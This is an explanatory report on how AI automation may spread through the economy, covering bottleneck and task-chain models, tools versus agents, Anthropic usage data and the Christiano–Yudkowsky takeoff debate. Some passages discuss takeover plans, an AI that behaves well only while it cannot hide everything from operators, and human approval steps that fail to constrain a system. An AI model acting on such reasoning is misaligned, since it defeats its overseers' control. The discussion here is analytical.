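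The last column shows why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt machines in bundles. One or two machines lose money, but five are very profitable, because each one frees time that makes the others' output more valuable. At the same price, a firm would buy no machines at *m* = 0.80 and four at *m* = 0.81. That tiny improvement in the technology would raise output about ninefold, although the machines would cost nearly as much as the extra output is worth.

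### Pay can rise until the last steps go

Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation because the steps left to people are bottlenecks that determine the value of the whole product. Whether employment also rises depends on demand. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day until a new tool lets each make ten. The firm then needs only one worker if customers want no more calculators than before, but it hires additional workers if lower prices attract enough new customers.

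The number of tasks in a job also matters. Imas imagines a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm would save the worker's whole wage if that were the last task left, but would have to keep paying the worker if people still had to do 19 others. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose work combines seven or eight.

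A reader's comment below the essay points out that firms might wait until they could automate nearly every task in a job, and then replace the workers almost overnight. Rising pay in an occupation is therefore weak evidence that its workers are safe. Gans is more cautious about wages once full automation becomes credible, because the worker's contribution may be more valuable than ever, but the employer also has a better alternative.

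### When the first tasks save nothing

Automating some of a person's tasks might make them worse at the rest, contrary to what the focus mechanism assumes. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) starts from the observation that firms usually hire people for whole jobs instead of buying labour one task at a time. One possible reason is that doing a task makes a person better at related tasks. If so, automating the task removes some of that learning.

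Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each half takes four hours and an AI system can write the code instantly. If the programmer debugs the AI's code as fast as their own, the work takes four hours instead of eight. If they debug it at 80% of that speed because it is unfamiliar, debugging takes five hours and the AI saves three. At 50%, debugging takes all eight hours and the AI saves no time. Below 50%, the programmer would finish sooner by writing the code themselves.

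Now suppose the AI system also learns to debug. The eight hours fall to zero, so all of the savings came from automating the second half of the job, even though each half originally took the same time. Trammell calls a cluster of tasks with strong learning effects between them a *workflow*, and concludes that most of the gain comes from automating the later tasks in each one.

If machines also learn by doing, and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person, then automating two jobs should add more than twice as much as automating one. Commenting on Trammell's argument at his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen expects AI-driven growth to take off much more slowly than the power of the models might suggest, and then "all at once", but he gives no date.

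### Chains of AI steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a product that requires a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step manually, or can have AI do it and then check the result (*augmentation*). A step counts as *automated* only if its output goes into another AI step without anyone checking it. A *chain* is a run of AI steps with one human check at the end.

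A data scientist, for example, might define a business question, find the data, analyse it, write a report and present the findings. AI could do the middle three steps as a chain, with the data scientist checking only the report.

If checking one attempt takes time *t* and AI succeeds with probability *q*, the worker needs 1/*q* attempts on average, so the expected time is *t/q*. For a chain, *t* is the time to check the last step, and *q* is all the steps' success rates multiplied together, as in Kremer's model. Longer chains fail more often but need fewer checks.

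Demirer and colleagues work through a case with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 units of time. Having AI do all three in a chain takes only 15.6. The chain succeeds about one time in four (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90), so the worker checks about four attempts on average, at 4 units of time each. AI does the second step even though it is bad at it, because stopping for a person to do it would take longer than checking the extra failed attempts.

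This result depends heavily on the assumption that a 4-unit check of the final output catches any mistake in the first step, which takes the worker 25 units to check by itself. That is plausible for software that either runs or doesn't, but less so for a legal opinion, where an error in the research might not show in the finished text. If the worker had to check all three steps on every attempt, the chain would take about 127 units, far longer than doing everything by hand.

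The order of the steps also affects how much AI helps. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, two steps are fairly easy for AI and two are hard. If easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 units. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI can chain them, and the total falls to about 24. The paper measures this with a *fragmentation index*, which is higher when the steps AI does well are scattered. If each step takes at least as long by hand as one check, the index depends on order only through the sum of qᵢ₋₁ × qᵢ over neighbouring steps. Placing reliable steps next to each other raises this sum and lowers the index.

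Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. Splitting a job lets the firm pay for less skill in each position, but passing work between people takes time. Demirer and colleagues give the example of professors who wipe their own boards. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding one mid-lecture would cost more than it saved. AI reduces the skill that jobs require and could also make handing over work easier, so in the model jobs could become either broader or narrower.

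### Three tests of the chain model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could do, which it was already doing, and in what order people did them. They took the first from existing ratings of roughly 18,000 tasks in O\*NET, the standard American database of occupations, and the second from a 2025 index of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they asked GPT-5-mini to supply it. They also used a catalogue of 525 business processes whose steps practitioners had documented in order, and gave each of the 13,482 steps the AI labels of the most similar O\*NET task.

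In the first test, AI steps occurred in runs more than they did in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same data. But the average run was only 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Most AI use in these data was therefore the checked, one-step kind, which gets none of the savings from chaining. The usage index dates from 2025, and runs may well have become longer since.

They then tested whether AI is more likely to do a step when it also does an adjacent one, and found that it was 11 percentage points more likely. Much of this gap reflected differences between occupations, and it fell to 4 or 5 points when they compared similar tasks in different occupations. In those comparisons, whether AI did a step two places away made no clear difference.

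The final test compared workflows with the same share of steps suitable for AI, to see whether AI did less where those steps were scattered. In the business processes, when fragmentation was one standard deviation higher, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. In O\*NET, the effect was close to zero and statistically undetectable. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the test works better on the business processes because people recorded the order of the steps, while a language model had to guess it for O\*NET. This is reasonable, but the business processes also cover a narrower range of work and have less reliable AI labels.

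These are correlations, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge. They also concern where people use AI, and don't test whether its economic benefits arrive suddenly.

### Smooth progress, then a steep rise

The chain model shows most clearly how steady progress in AI could have little effect on output for years and then a large one. In an invented workflow of 20 steps, each step takes a person an hour. Checking an AI's attempt also takes an hour, however many steps the attempt covers. The AI fails at 80% of steps at first, and its failure rate halves every year.

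| Year | AI failure rate per step | Output per hour if AI can attempt every step | Output per hour if a person must do step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 5% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 12.1 | 5.6 |
| 6 | 1.25% | 15.6 | 6.1 |

AI's success rate on each step rises from 20% to 60% in the first year, but output doesn't change because AI isn't worth using until it succeeds at about 69% of steps. At that rate, chains of three steps break even. The useful chains then lengthen to five steps in year 2, ten in year 3 and all twenty in year 4. Output more than quadruples between years 2 and 4.

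In the last column, a human must do one step in the middle of the chain. That step takes an hour and splits the chain in two, which adds another check. Output can then reach at most 6.7 times its original level, compared with 20 times if AI can do every step.

Demirer and colleagues show that in their model, a firm's costs change continuously as AI improves, but the benefit from the next improvement jumps at the point where the firm reorganises its work. They compare this to steam, electricity and computers, which did little for productivity until firms had rebuilt production around them.

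The steep stretch also requires AI to carry out long sequences of different steps with nobody checking in between, which is part of what a general agent does. A chain of narrow tools could in principle do the same work, but if only general agents can do it reliably, the largest gains would arrive at about the same time as the agents. Success rates would multiply in the same way for any takeover plan that needed many steps to go right.

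### What the pattern depends on

One important assumption is that steps fail independently. Under that assumption, AI that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole chain 12% of the time. If the same number of failures all fell in the hardest tenth of cases, it would complete the chain 90% of the time. Real failures are probably somewhere between these extremes. The more they cluster in a few hard cases, the earlier AI becomes useful. AI that notices and fixes its own mistakes would also shorten the flat stretch, because an early mistake would no longer spoil everything after it.

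Checking must also stay quick as the chain gets longer. The table assumes that checking takes one hour, whether the chain has one step or twenty. If checking time grew in proportion to the chain's length, each step would take at least an hour to check, which is no faster than doing it by hand, so AI would never save any time.

The economy may grow smoothly even if output from single workflows rises steeply. Suppose 1,000 equally important workflows each take off suddenly. If their takeoff dates are spread evenly over twenty years, 50 take off each year, and national output rises fairly smoothly. If the dates are spread over only two years, 500 take off each year. Improvements in one widely used AI model would bring the dates closer together, while differences in difficulty, regulation and management would spread them out. Demirer and colleagues assume in the economy-wide version of their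 model that firms differ in how well they can use AI. Adding the firms together gives a smooth production function with σ below 1, like the one in the previous section.

*Data-Driven Automation* gives a reason to doubt that the steep part must come at all. In its simulations with complementary tasks, the automated share grows roughly with the logarithm of time, so it rises about as much between years 10 and 100 as between years 1 and 10. Letting machines use data from one another's tasks raises the automated share but not its long-run growth rate, because firms already collect data fairly evenly across tasks and borrowed data adds little. Trammell's argument that automation pays more at larger scale depends on machines' learning having a stronger effect than it does in these simulations.

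### Is a half-automated job worth much?

The models disagree most about the value of automating the first few steps. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, with free machines 90% as good as the worker, automating the first step more than doubles output, and automating the last one cuts it by about nine-tenths. In Trammell's example, automating the first half of the job adds nothing, and all the gain comes from automating the second half. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the value depends on where the steps are, so a step that AI does well may be worth little to automate by itself but a good deal when it is next to others that AI does well.

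The disagreement is partly about how automating one task affects a person's remaining work. Gans's lawyer uses the time saved on document review to think harder about strategy. But a lawyer who hasn't read the documents may know the case less well and devise a worse strategy. Both effects could occur in the same office, and the balance between them probably varies with the kind of work.

There is some evidence for programmers. Trammell reads a study by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin as finding roughly the loss of learning in the debugging example. For most other occupations, the necessary measurements are missing. Gans proposes recording how long workers spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, and how well they do the tasks they keep. If they do those tasks better, partial automation could produce large economic gains while AI still needs people at many steps. If they do them worse,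 most of the gains will have to wait until AI can do whole workflows.

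## Could narrow tools transform the economy without general agents?

When AI takes over only part of a job, people still have to decide what needs doing, pass the work from one step to the next and check the results. If that work costs firms little, narrow tools could automate much of the economy while general agents are still years away. If it costs a lot, firms have a strong reason to buy agents instead.

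### The case for tools

The engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the most detailed argument for narrow tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that does a set task with limited time and resources.

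In Drexler's proposal, one of the AI services is developing new services. When a customer needs something new, AI development systems build and test a product for a purpose that people choose. The industry of AI systems as a whole then has general ability, without any single system needing it. In Drexler's example of searching for a cancer cure, separate systems would model cells, plan experiments and compare research proposals, while people kept control of budgets and patient trials, as the law already requires.

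Drexler accepts that competition will force people to hand some decisions to machines where speed is critical, as in missile defence and financial trading. He doesn't think this applies to strategy, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and an executive can quickly choose from a short list.

He counts agents with stable, bounded tasks as services, and he expects somebody to build general agents eventually unless others prevent it. He mainly argues that very capable services will come first, or easily could, and that general agents will arrive in a world that already has those services.

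AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is probably the best-known success of a specialised system. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. People still have to choose which diseases to study, and a drug company that uses AlphaFold still has to spend years on trials. Because those trials delay new drugs, a huge advance in biology may add little to GDP for a long time.

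### Why stop at partial automation?

Keeping people involved may also be the cheapest choice, because the last few per cent of accuracy cost so much. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that AI improves predictably with more data, more computing power and larger models, but each improvement costs more than the one before. A firm should therefore stop improving its AI when the next improvement would cost more than the wages it saves.

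Suppose a firm pays $1 million a year in wages for one task. An AI system that does half of the work costs $50,000 a year, and each halving of the remaining human work doubles the cost of the system. (These numbers are invented, and the table is in thousands of dollars.)

| Share of work AI does | Remaining wages | Cost of AI system | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
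| 50% | 500 | 50 | 550 | 505 |
| 75% | 250 | 100 | 350 | 260 |
| 87.5% | 125 | 200 | **325** | 145 |
| 93.8% | 63 | 400 | 463 | **103** |
| 96.9% | 31 | 800 | 831 | 111 |

A single firm does best by automating 87.5% of the task. If ten firms share the system, the best level rises to about 94%. Adding more firms raises it further, but some human work always remains.

Li and colleagues estimated the cost of automating 420 visual tasks across 263 American occupations. They surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts, partly to learn how accurately each task must be done. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worth its cost only for work that accounts for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. The figure rises sharply if one provider serves the whole economy, and firms that adopt such a system typically automate most of the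 task.

The 11% is a poor guide to what language models can do in 2026. It covers only computer vision, and Li and colleagues expect a much larger share once other kinds of AI are included. A firm that rents a general-purpose model also shares the cost of its training with millions of other users. A general agent that did 94% of a job and returned the rest to a person would also be partial automation, and would fit the result as well as a narrow tool would.

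### The case for agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that agents will outcompete tools on both cost and intelligence. On cost, it argues that the person supervising an AI system comes to limit its performance, because better software doesn't speed up the human part of the work. The person may also start to make the results worse. Branwen gives the example of chess players who teamed up with programs in the 1990s. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, but later they mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and by around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

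The argument from intelligence is that acting helps a system learn and think. An AI system gets more from the same computing power if it chooses which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Branwen adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by not acting, so the best agent should never be worse than the best tool.

That last step shows only that a suitable agent could match any tool. A buyer also needs to trust the agent to hold back when it should. Language models have also learned a great deal from predicting fixed collections of text, without acting in the world. Companies have since added training in which models do act, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives customer demand for agents as a reason.

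Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* relies most on the usefulness of planning. Selling a new product, running a research programme and winning an election all involve choosing among actions by predicting their results. Planning helps most in new and complicated situations that allow little trial and error. It can help even when an AI system only supplies information, because a good answer may depend on deciding what to look up and in what order.

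Carlsmith is cautious about how far to take this argument, because people have often been wrong when they assumed that a machine would need a certain human ability to do a certain task. Someone might have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of the world, but the cars of 2022 had little. Carlsmith also says that many of Drexler's arguments are about agents that improve themselves or have unlimited goals, so they mostly don't address the case for more ordinary planning agents. Carlsmith would be considerably reassured if planning turned out not to be especially useful.

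Anthropic provides some evidence of how much time human checking takes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. This is a share of delays, not of all working time, so removing the people wouldn't make the work five times faster. An AI company is also likely to reach this bottleneck earlier than most firms.

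### Working alone or only assisting

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a model to compare AI that can work alone with AI that can only assist. People in the model carry out projects, such as drafting a contract or dealing with a customer, and differ in how much they know. Someone with a knowledge level of 0.6 completes 60% of projects unaided and can take the rest to an expert. Each question takes some of the expert's time, so firms give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep experts for the exceptions.

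AI is treated as a large supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. *Autonomous* AI can carry out projects and answer questions, while *non-autonomous* AI can only answer questions. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time in both cases.

Total output is always higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only assist, because assist-only AI needs a person on every project and some of the computing power goes unused. Suppose the AI's knowledge is 0.85, meaning that an agent working alone completes 85% of its projects, and there is enough computing power for ten agents per person. With assist-only AI, output can't exceed one completed project per person in each period. With autonomous AI, the agents alone complete 8.5 projects per person.

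The effect on wages depends on how much workers know. For example, if workers know nothing about the field, they take every project to an AI agent for help, and each question takes the agent half as long as a project would. One agent can then support two workers, and together they complete 1.7 projects. If the agent is autonomous, it could have completed 0.85 projects alone, so the firm must pay that much for it, which leaves each worker 0.425. An assist-only agent has no other use, so it costs nothing and each worker earns 0.85, twice as much.

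The most knowledgeable experts do better with autonomous AI because they can supervise it. Autonomous agents fail at 15% of their projects, so an expert who spends half a period on each question can support about 13 agents. If the expert's knowledge is 0.95, each agent's success rate rises from 85% to 95%, which adds about 1.33 projects, compared with the 0.95 the expert would complete alone. People whose knowledge equals the AI's are always worse off with autonomous AI because it is a perfect substitute for them.

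Ide and Talamàs think this explains why studies of AI at work seem to conflict. Most of the studies in which beginners gained the most were of AI that assists workers. In their model, a government rule that limited AI to assisting would raise pay for the lowest-paid workers but reduce total output.

The output result favours general agents less than it seems to. "Autonomous" here means able to complete a project without a person, so an agent that only handled customer service would qualify. The model also assumes an unlimited supply of equally valuable projects and leaves out accidents. If weak links limited output, the extra 8.5 projects would be worth much less.

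### One job, worked both ways

Insurance claims handling suits tools well because its steps follow a fairly fixed order. The times below are invented averages, in minutes, for a claim about water damage in a house.

| Step | By hand | With narrow tools | What is left for the handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the claim | 10 | 2 | Confirm the details |
| Check that the policy covers it | 15 | 4 | Compare the answer with the policy |
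| Collect photographs and invoices | 20 | 8 | Chase missing documents |
| Estimate the cost of repairs | 25 | 6 | Look for anything implausible |
| Screen for fraud | 10 | 3 | Review the warning flags |
| Decide what to pay | 15 | 10 | Make the decision |
| Write to the customer and pay | 10 | 2 | Approve the letter |
| Deal with disputes and oddities | 15 | 15 | Everything |
| **Total** | **120** | **50** | |

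With these tools, each handler gets through 2.4 times as many claims. Faster tools wouldn't help, because the handler does all of the remaining 50 minutes of work on each claim. Half of that time goes on checking the tools' work, chasing documents and moving the claim along.

Now suppose one system takes each claim through every step. It sends the 20 most unusual claims in every 100 to a handler, who spends 90 minutes on each. The handler also checks a tenth of the other 80, spending 15 minutes on each. Handlers then spend an average of about 19 minutes per claim, so each gets through 6.3 times as many claims as by hand.

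This system doesn't need to be a general agent. Because the steps come in a fixed order, ordinary software could pass each claim from one narrow tool to the next and send anything unusual to a person.

A general agent would be more useful for the unusual claims, such as a leak that started in a neighbour's flat, where two insurers dispute the bill and the builder has gone bankrupt. If it could settle half of these claims, the handler's time would fall to about 10 minutes per claim, and output per handler would reach nearly 12 times its original level.

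The bounded system saves 84% of the original working time. The general agent saves only another 7%, but that extra saving nearly doubles output per handler. Tools therefore seem able to do almost everything if we count hours saved, but the largest gains still seem to need agents if we look at output per worker.

The gain also depends on how much checking the insurer wants. A 15-minute check costs $10 if a handler costs $40 an hour. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $500 on average and a check always catches it, checking every routine claim saves money only when the system gets more than 2% of them wrong. With those checks, the handler's time rises to 30 minutes per claim, and output per handler is four times the original level instead of 6.3 times. Firms have less reason to check a system as it becomes more reliable, even if nothing else about it changes.

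Many jobs have fewer routine cases than this one. Someone launching a product or negotiating a merger deals mostly with exceptions, so a fixed sequence of tools would save much less.

### How are firms using AI?

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic and covers only its own products. Its Economic Index divides uses of Claude into *automation*, where a person hands over the task, and *augmentation*, where the two work together. Firms can also have their own software call Claude directly through a programming interface. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through this interface as automation, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Anthropic (2026) reports that augmentation had risen slightly in both by February 2026. The trade publication PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% of conversations in the app and describes the fall in automation through the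 interface as sharp.

Work can be automated in this sense without a general agent. For example, a program that has Claude label ten thousand emails fully automates that task, but uses the model as a narrow tool. The 77% therefore shows that firms are willing to delegate work, but not that they are using general agents.

How much people delegate depends partly on the product. In a June report, Anthropic (2026) compared Claude Code, its coding agent, with its chat and office products. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products, but only one human instruction in Claude Code. Claude Code also had more autonomy when the products used the same model, so the model's ability doesn't fully explain the difference.

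Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined human supervision of about a million individual actions that agents took through the interface, such as running code or sending a message. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%), probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one by one.

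People supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems.

These figures have weaknesses. Claude itself judged whether a person was involved, and it had no record of any checks customers made afterwards. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The data end in early 2026, and agents have improved a good deal since then.

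More recently, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) drew on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude and found few layoffs but less hiring. It also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. That result fits the chain model in the previous section, where much of the gain comes when a firm rearranges its work.

In most of this evidence, people set a bounded goal, an agent does a whole piece of work, and people check some of it. Drexler was right that firms would mostly buy bounded services and set the goals themselves. He expected many specialised systems to provide those services, but in practice one general model writes code, answers customers and drafts blog posts. Branwen was right about the direction of change, at least among experienced users, who approve fewer steps in advance.

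How firms use a model is weak evidence of whether it could act as a general agent. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. An economy could appear to run on narrow tools even if the model behind many of them could do much more.

### When narrow agents add up to a general one

Bounded systems working together might also behave like a general agent. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the hypothetical example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning this way. One system proposes plans and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the chosen plan into tasks for further systems. The combined system tries to raise the company's earnings even though none of its parts does. It also has strategic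 awareness, one of the paper's criteria for dangerous AI.

Drexler argues that a system made of many agents isn't equivalent to one large agent, and that its designers can keep the parts separate, test them individually and set them to check one another. But he also says interactions between services could produce unwanted agent-like behaviour, and there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

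The claims system shows how a firm might move from narrow tools to a general agent. At first, the system follows a fixed list of steps, settles each claim and stops. Suppose the insurer then adds a component whose goal is to reduce the cost of claims, and allows it to redesign the rest of the system. It might adjust the fraud screening, bargain with builders, or discover that slow replies make customers give up. This goal has no natural end, and the system can now take on kinds of work that nobody planned. It is therefore a general agent by this report's definition, although most of its parts are still the same narrow tools.

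Keeping a person in the process helps only if that person can change what happens. Carlsmith points out that if the human step doesn't constrain the system as a whole, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine performs it. A manager who has to approve 300 changes a day probably doesn't constrain the system. The insurer could end up with such a system by adding one component at a time, each of which saved money, without ever deciding to buy a general agent.

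## Why might the economy change before AI becomes dangerous?

The insurer in the last example saved money with every component it added, long before the whole system could threaten anyone. Paul Christiano expects AI in general to develop roughly this way, with weaker but profitable systems changing the economy before any very powerful system exists. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect the same order because a research job requires more abilities than most other jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it because institutions are slow to give new technology real power.

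### Weaker versions come first

Christiano made the case in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, which revisited some older arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse system would already transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great.
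3. Companies will see the profits coming and invest heavily, so they will build each system about as soon as they can.
4. The most powerful systems will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed a great deal.

Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI system capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train a less capable system that still transformed the world, and earn enormous profits for six months.

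How much the economy changes before AI becomes dangerous depends on how long AI takes to double in usefulness when its output catches up with people's. Christiano guessed about a year. In the invented example below, people's output starts at 100 units a year and grows 3% a year, while AI's starts at 1 unit and doubles every year.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Growth in total output that year |
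|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 109 | 8 | 7% |
| 5 | 116 | 32 | 15% |
| 6 | 119 | 64 | 24% |
| 7 | 123 | 128 | 37% |

AI overtakes people in year 7. Total output has by then more than doubled in four years without doubling in any single year, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If AI's output doubled every month instead, it would overtake people's within seven months of reaching 1% of it, and annual statistics would show almost nothing beforehand. There is a slightly worse AI system at every moment in both cases, so step 1 can't settle the question by itself. (The table also simply adds the two outputs together, as if AI could replace people at everything. With weak links, growth would be slower.)

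### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted step 1 but thought it proved very little. He said that an almost-critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first critical one. A pile's behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the chain dies out, but if it is 1.001, the expected total has no limit. Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a similar threshold, where a tiny difference in design makes an enormous difference to the result.

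He rejected step 2 outright, arguing that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of the human impact on the world. Danger can also have thresholds. An AI system that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but that reason disappears once it is sure it can hide everything. People might therefore never see a smaller version of the disaster first.

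Christiano's answer about chimpanzees is that evolution did not select them for usefulness. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expects that if general ability is valuable, they will build it in as early as possible, while it is still weak. Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first general systems would be weaker than people. But he argued that a company could then give such a system 100 times more computing power, and he saw no reason why the next stage should take years.

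They also disagreed about investment, the third step. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from places where few people were looking, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did, so someone might spend $1 billion on the decisive approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Christiano replied that large jumps happen when a field moves from lone programmers to a big laboratory, which is how he explains AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. He expected that by the time AI is dangerous, any newcomer would be competing with an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars.

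Their predictions differed as follows:

| Subject | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| World output | A year of 10% growth before any catastrophe is "very likely", though perhaps too late to help | Stays on trend until an abrupt end |
| Income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model | Quickly reaches something under $10 million a year, then doubles every year | Could stagnate for five years, or leap within two |
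| Spending on AI research | Grows from around $10 billion a year to trillions | Grows rapidly only where regulation doesn't block the profits |
| Self-driving cars | Already widespread before the most powerful AI | The company that ends the world could build a true one, but approval would come too late |

Yudkowsky allowed that 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. It was harder to find evidence that would favor Yudkowsky's view before the end of the world. Christiano complained, reasonably, that a view compatible with almost any earlier event deserved no credit for predicting what happened, though this doesn't show that the view is false.

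Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement to test, which was how likely AI was to be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) lists his probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16% or more. Yudkowsky won, and Christiano confirmed the result. Christiano had said in advance that losing might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%.

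He had also warned that the result would be weak evidence about progress in crowded, economically important fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems. The warning seems right. The medal shows that AI can jump ahead in a neglected field, which supports Yudkowsky on step 3, but it doesn't show that AI can do the same in the fields where companies spend most. In the comments, Yudkowsky listed some events that would fit Christiano's view better than his own, including $10 trillion spent on training a single model and a four-year doubling of the world economy. Neither had happened by the time Christiano lost the bet.

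### Profitable AI that nobody is using yet

Christiano's argument depends on the economy keeping up with AI, but it may not, even if each system is only slightly better than the one before. Laws can slow economic change. Yudkowsky's example in the exchange is that scientists can design a vaccine in a day but then wait years for permission to sell it, so designing it in an hour would make no real difference. He expects the same of houses, aircraft and medical equipment, where he thinks the main costs come from regulation. Firms also have to change their habits and reorganise their work before AI saves them much. And a very capable system may be worth the cost of running for a chip designer but not for a letting agent.

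Suppose useful AI arrives two years before dangerous AI. Industries that produce a tenth of national output adopt it within those two years and double their production, while the rest take longer to adopt it. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between industries, total output rises by about 5% over the two years. Economists would notice that growth, but it is far slower than a doubling in four years.

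The gap could also be shorter than two years. Davidson's best-known forecast puts about three years between AI that can do 20% of jobs and AI that can do all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 40% chance that the gap is less than a year if AGI takes less computing power to train than he mainly assumes. In that case, a regulator with a two-year approval process would not have approved any of these systems before AI could do every job.

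Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines with less obstruction. He thought some countries might refuse to build them, but that the whole world was unlikely to. The change could also come through a few firms. He estimated that Google made up about 1% of the American economy and imagined it and its peers growing to 10–20%. Yudkowsky answered that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so countries can all refuse the same profitable change.

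Christiano's reply is stronger for the AI industry, which can use its own products and mostly needs chips, buildings and electricity, than for medicine or housing. His argument gives good reason to expect AI to transform some industries before it becomes dangerous, but less reason to expect the whole economy to double first. He also conceded that a delay could make the later change more abrupt. He thought a fast takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

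### Replacing a researcher takes many abilities

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett (2025) argue that AI will change the world more by automating ordinary work than by doing research, and that it will take over much of that ordinary work first. The heads of several AI companies instead expect research to be the main way AI changes the world.

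Research and development (R&D) directly contributes only a small share of economic growth. Labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private R&D accounted for 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D for an estimated 0.2 more, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. By one estimate, 10% more labour across the economy would raise output by about 6%, while 10% more R&D would raise it by little more than 1%. Firms also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. AI companies therefore have reason to seek most of their customers outside research.

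One objection is that research benefits many people who don't pay for it, so these figures may undercount its value. Erdil and Barnett answer that even if all growth in total factor productivity came from R&D, extra R&D would add about half as much to output as extra labour. That gap is much smaller than in the original comparison.

To examine what researchers do, Erdil and Barnett took the 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged which need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics. They counted six, including writing articles, applying for grants and teaching. The other eight included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Only one of the five most important tasks needed abstract reasoning alone.

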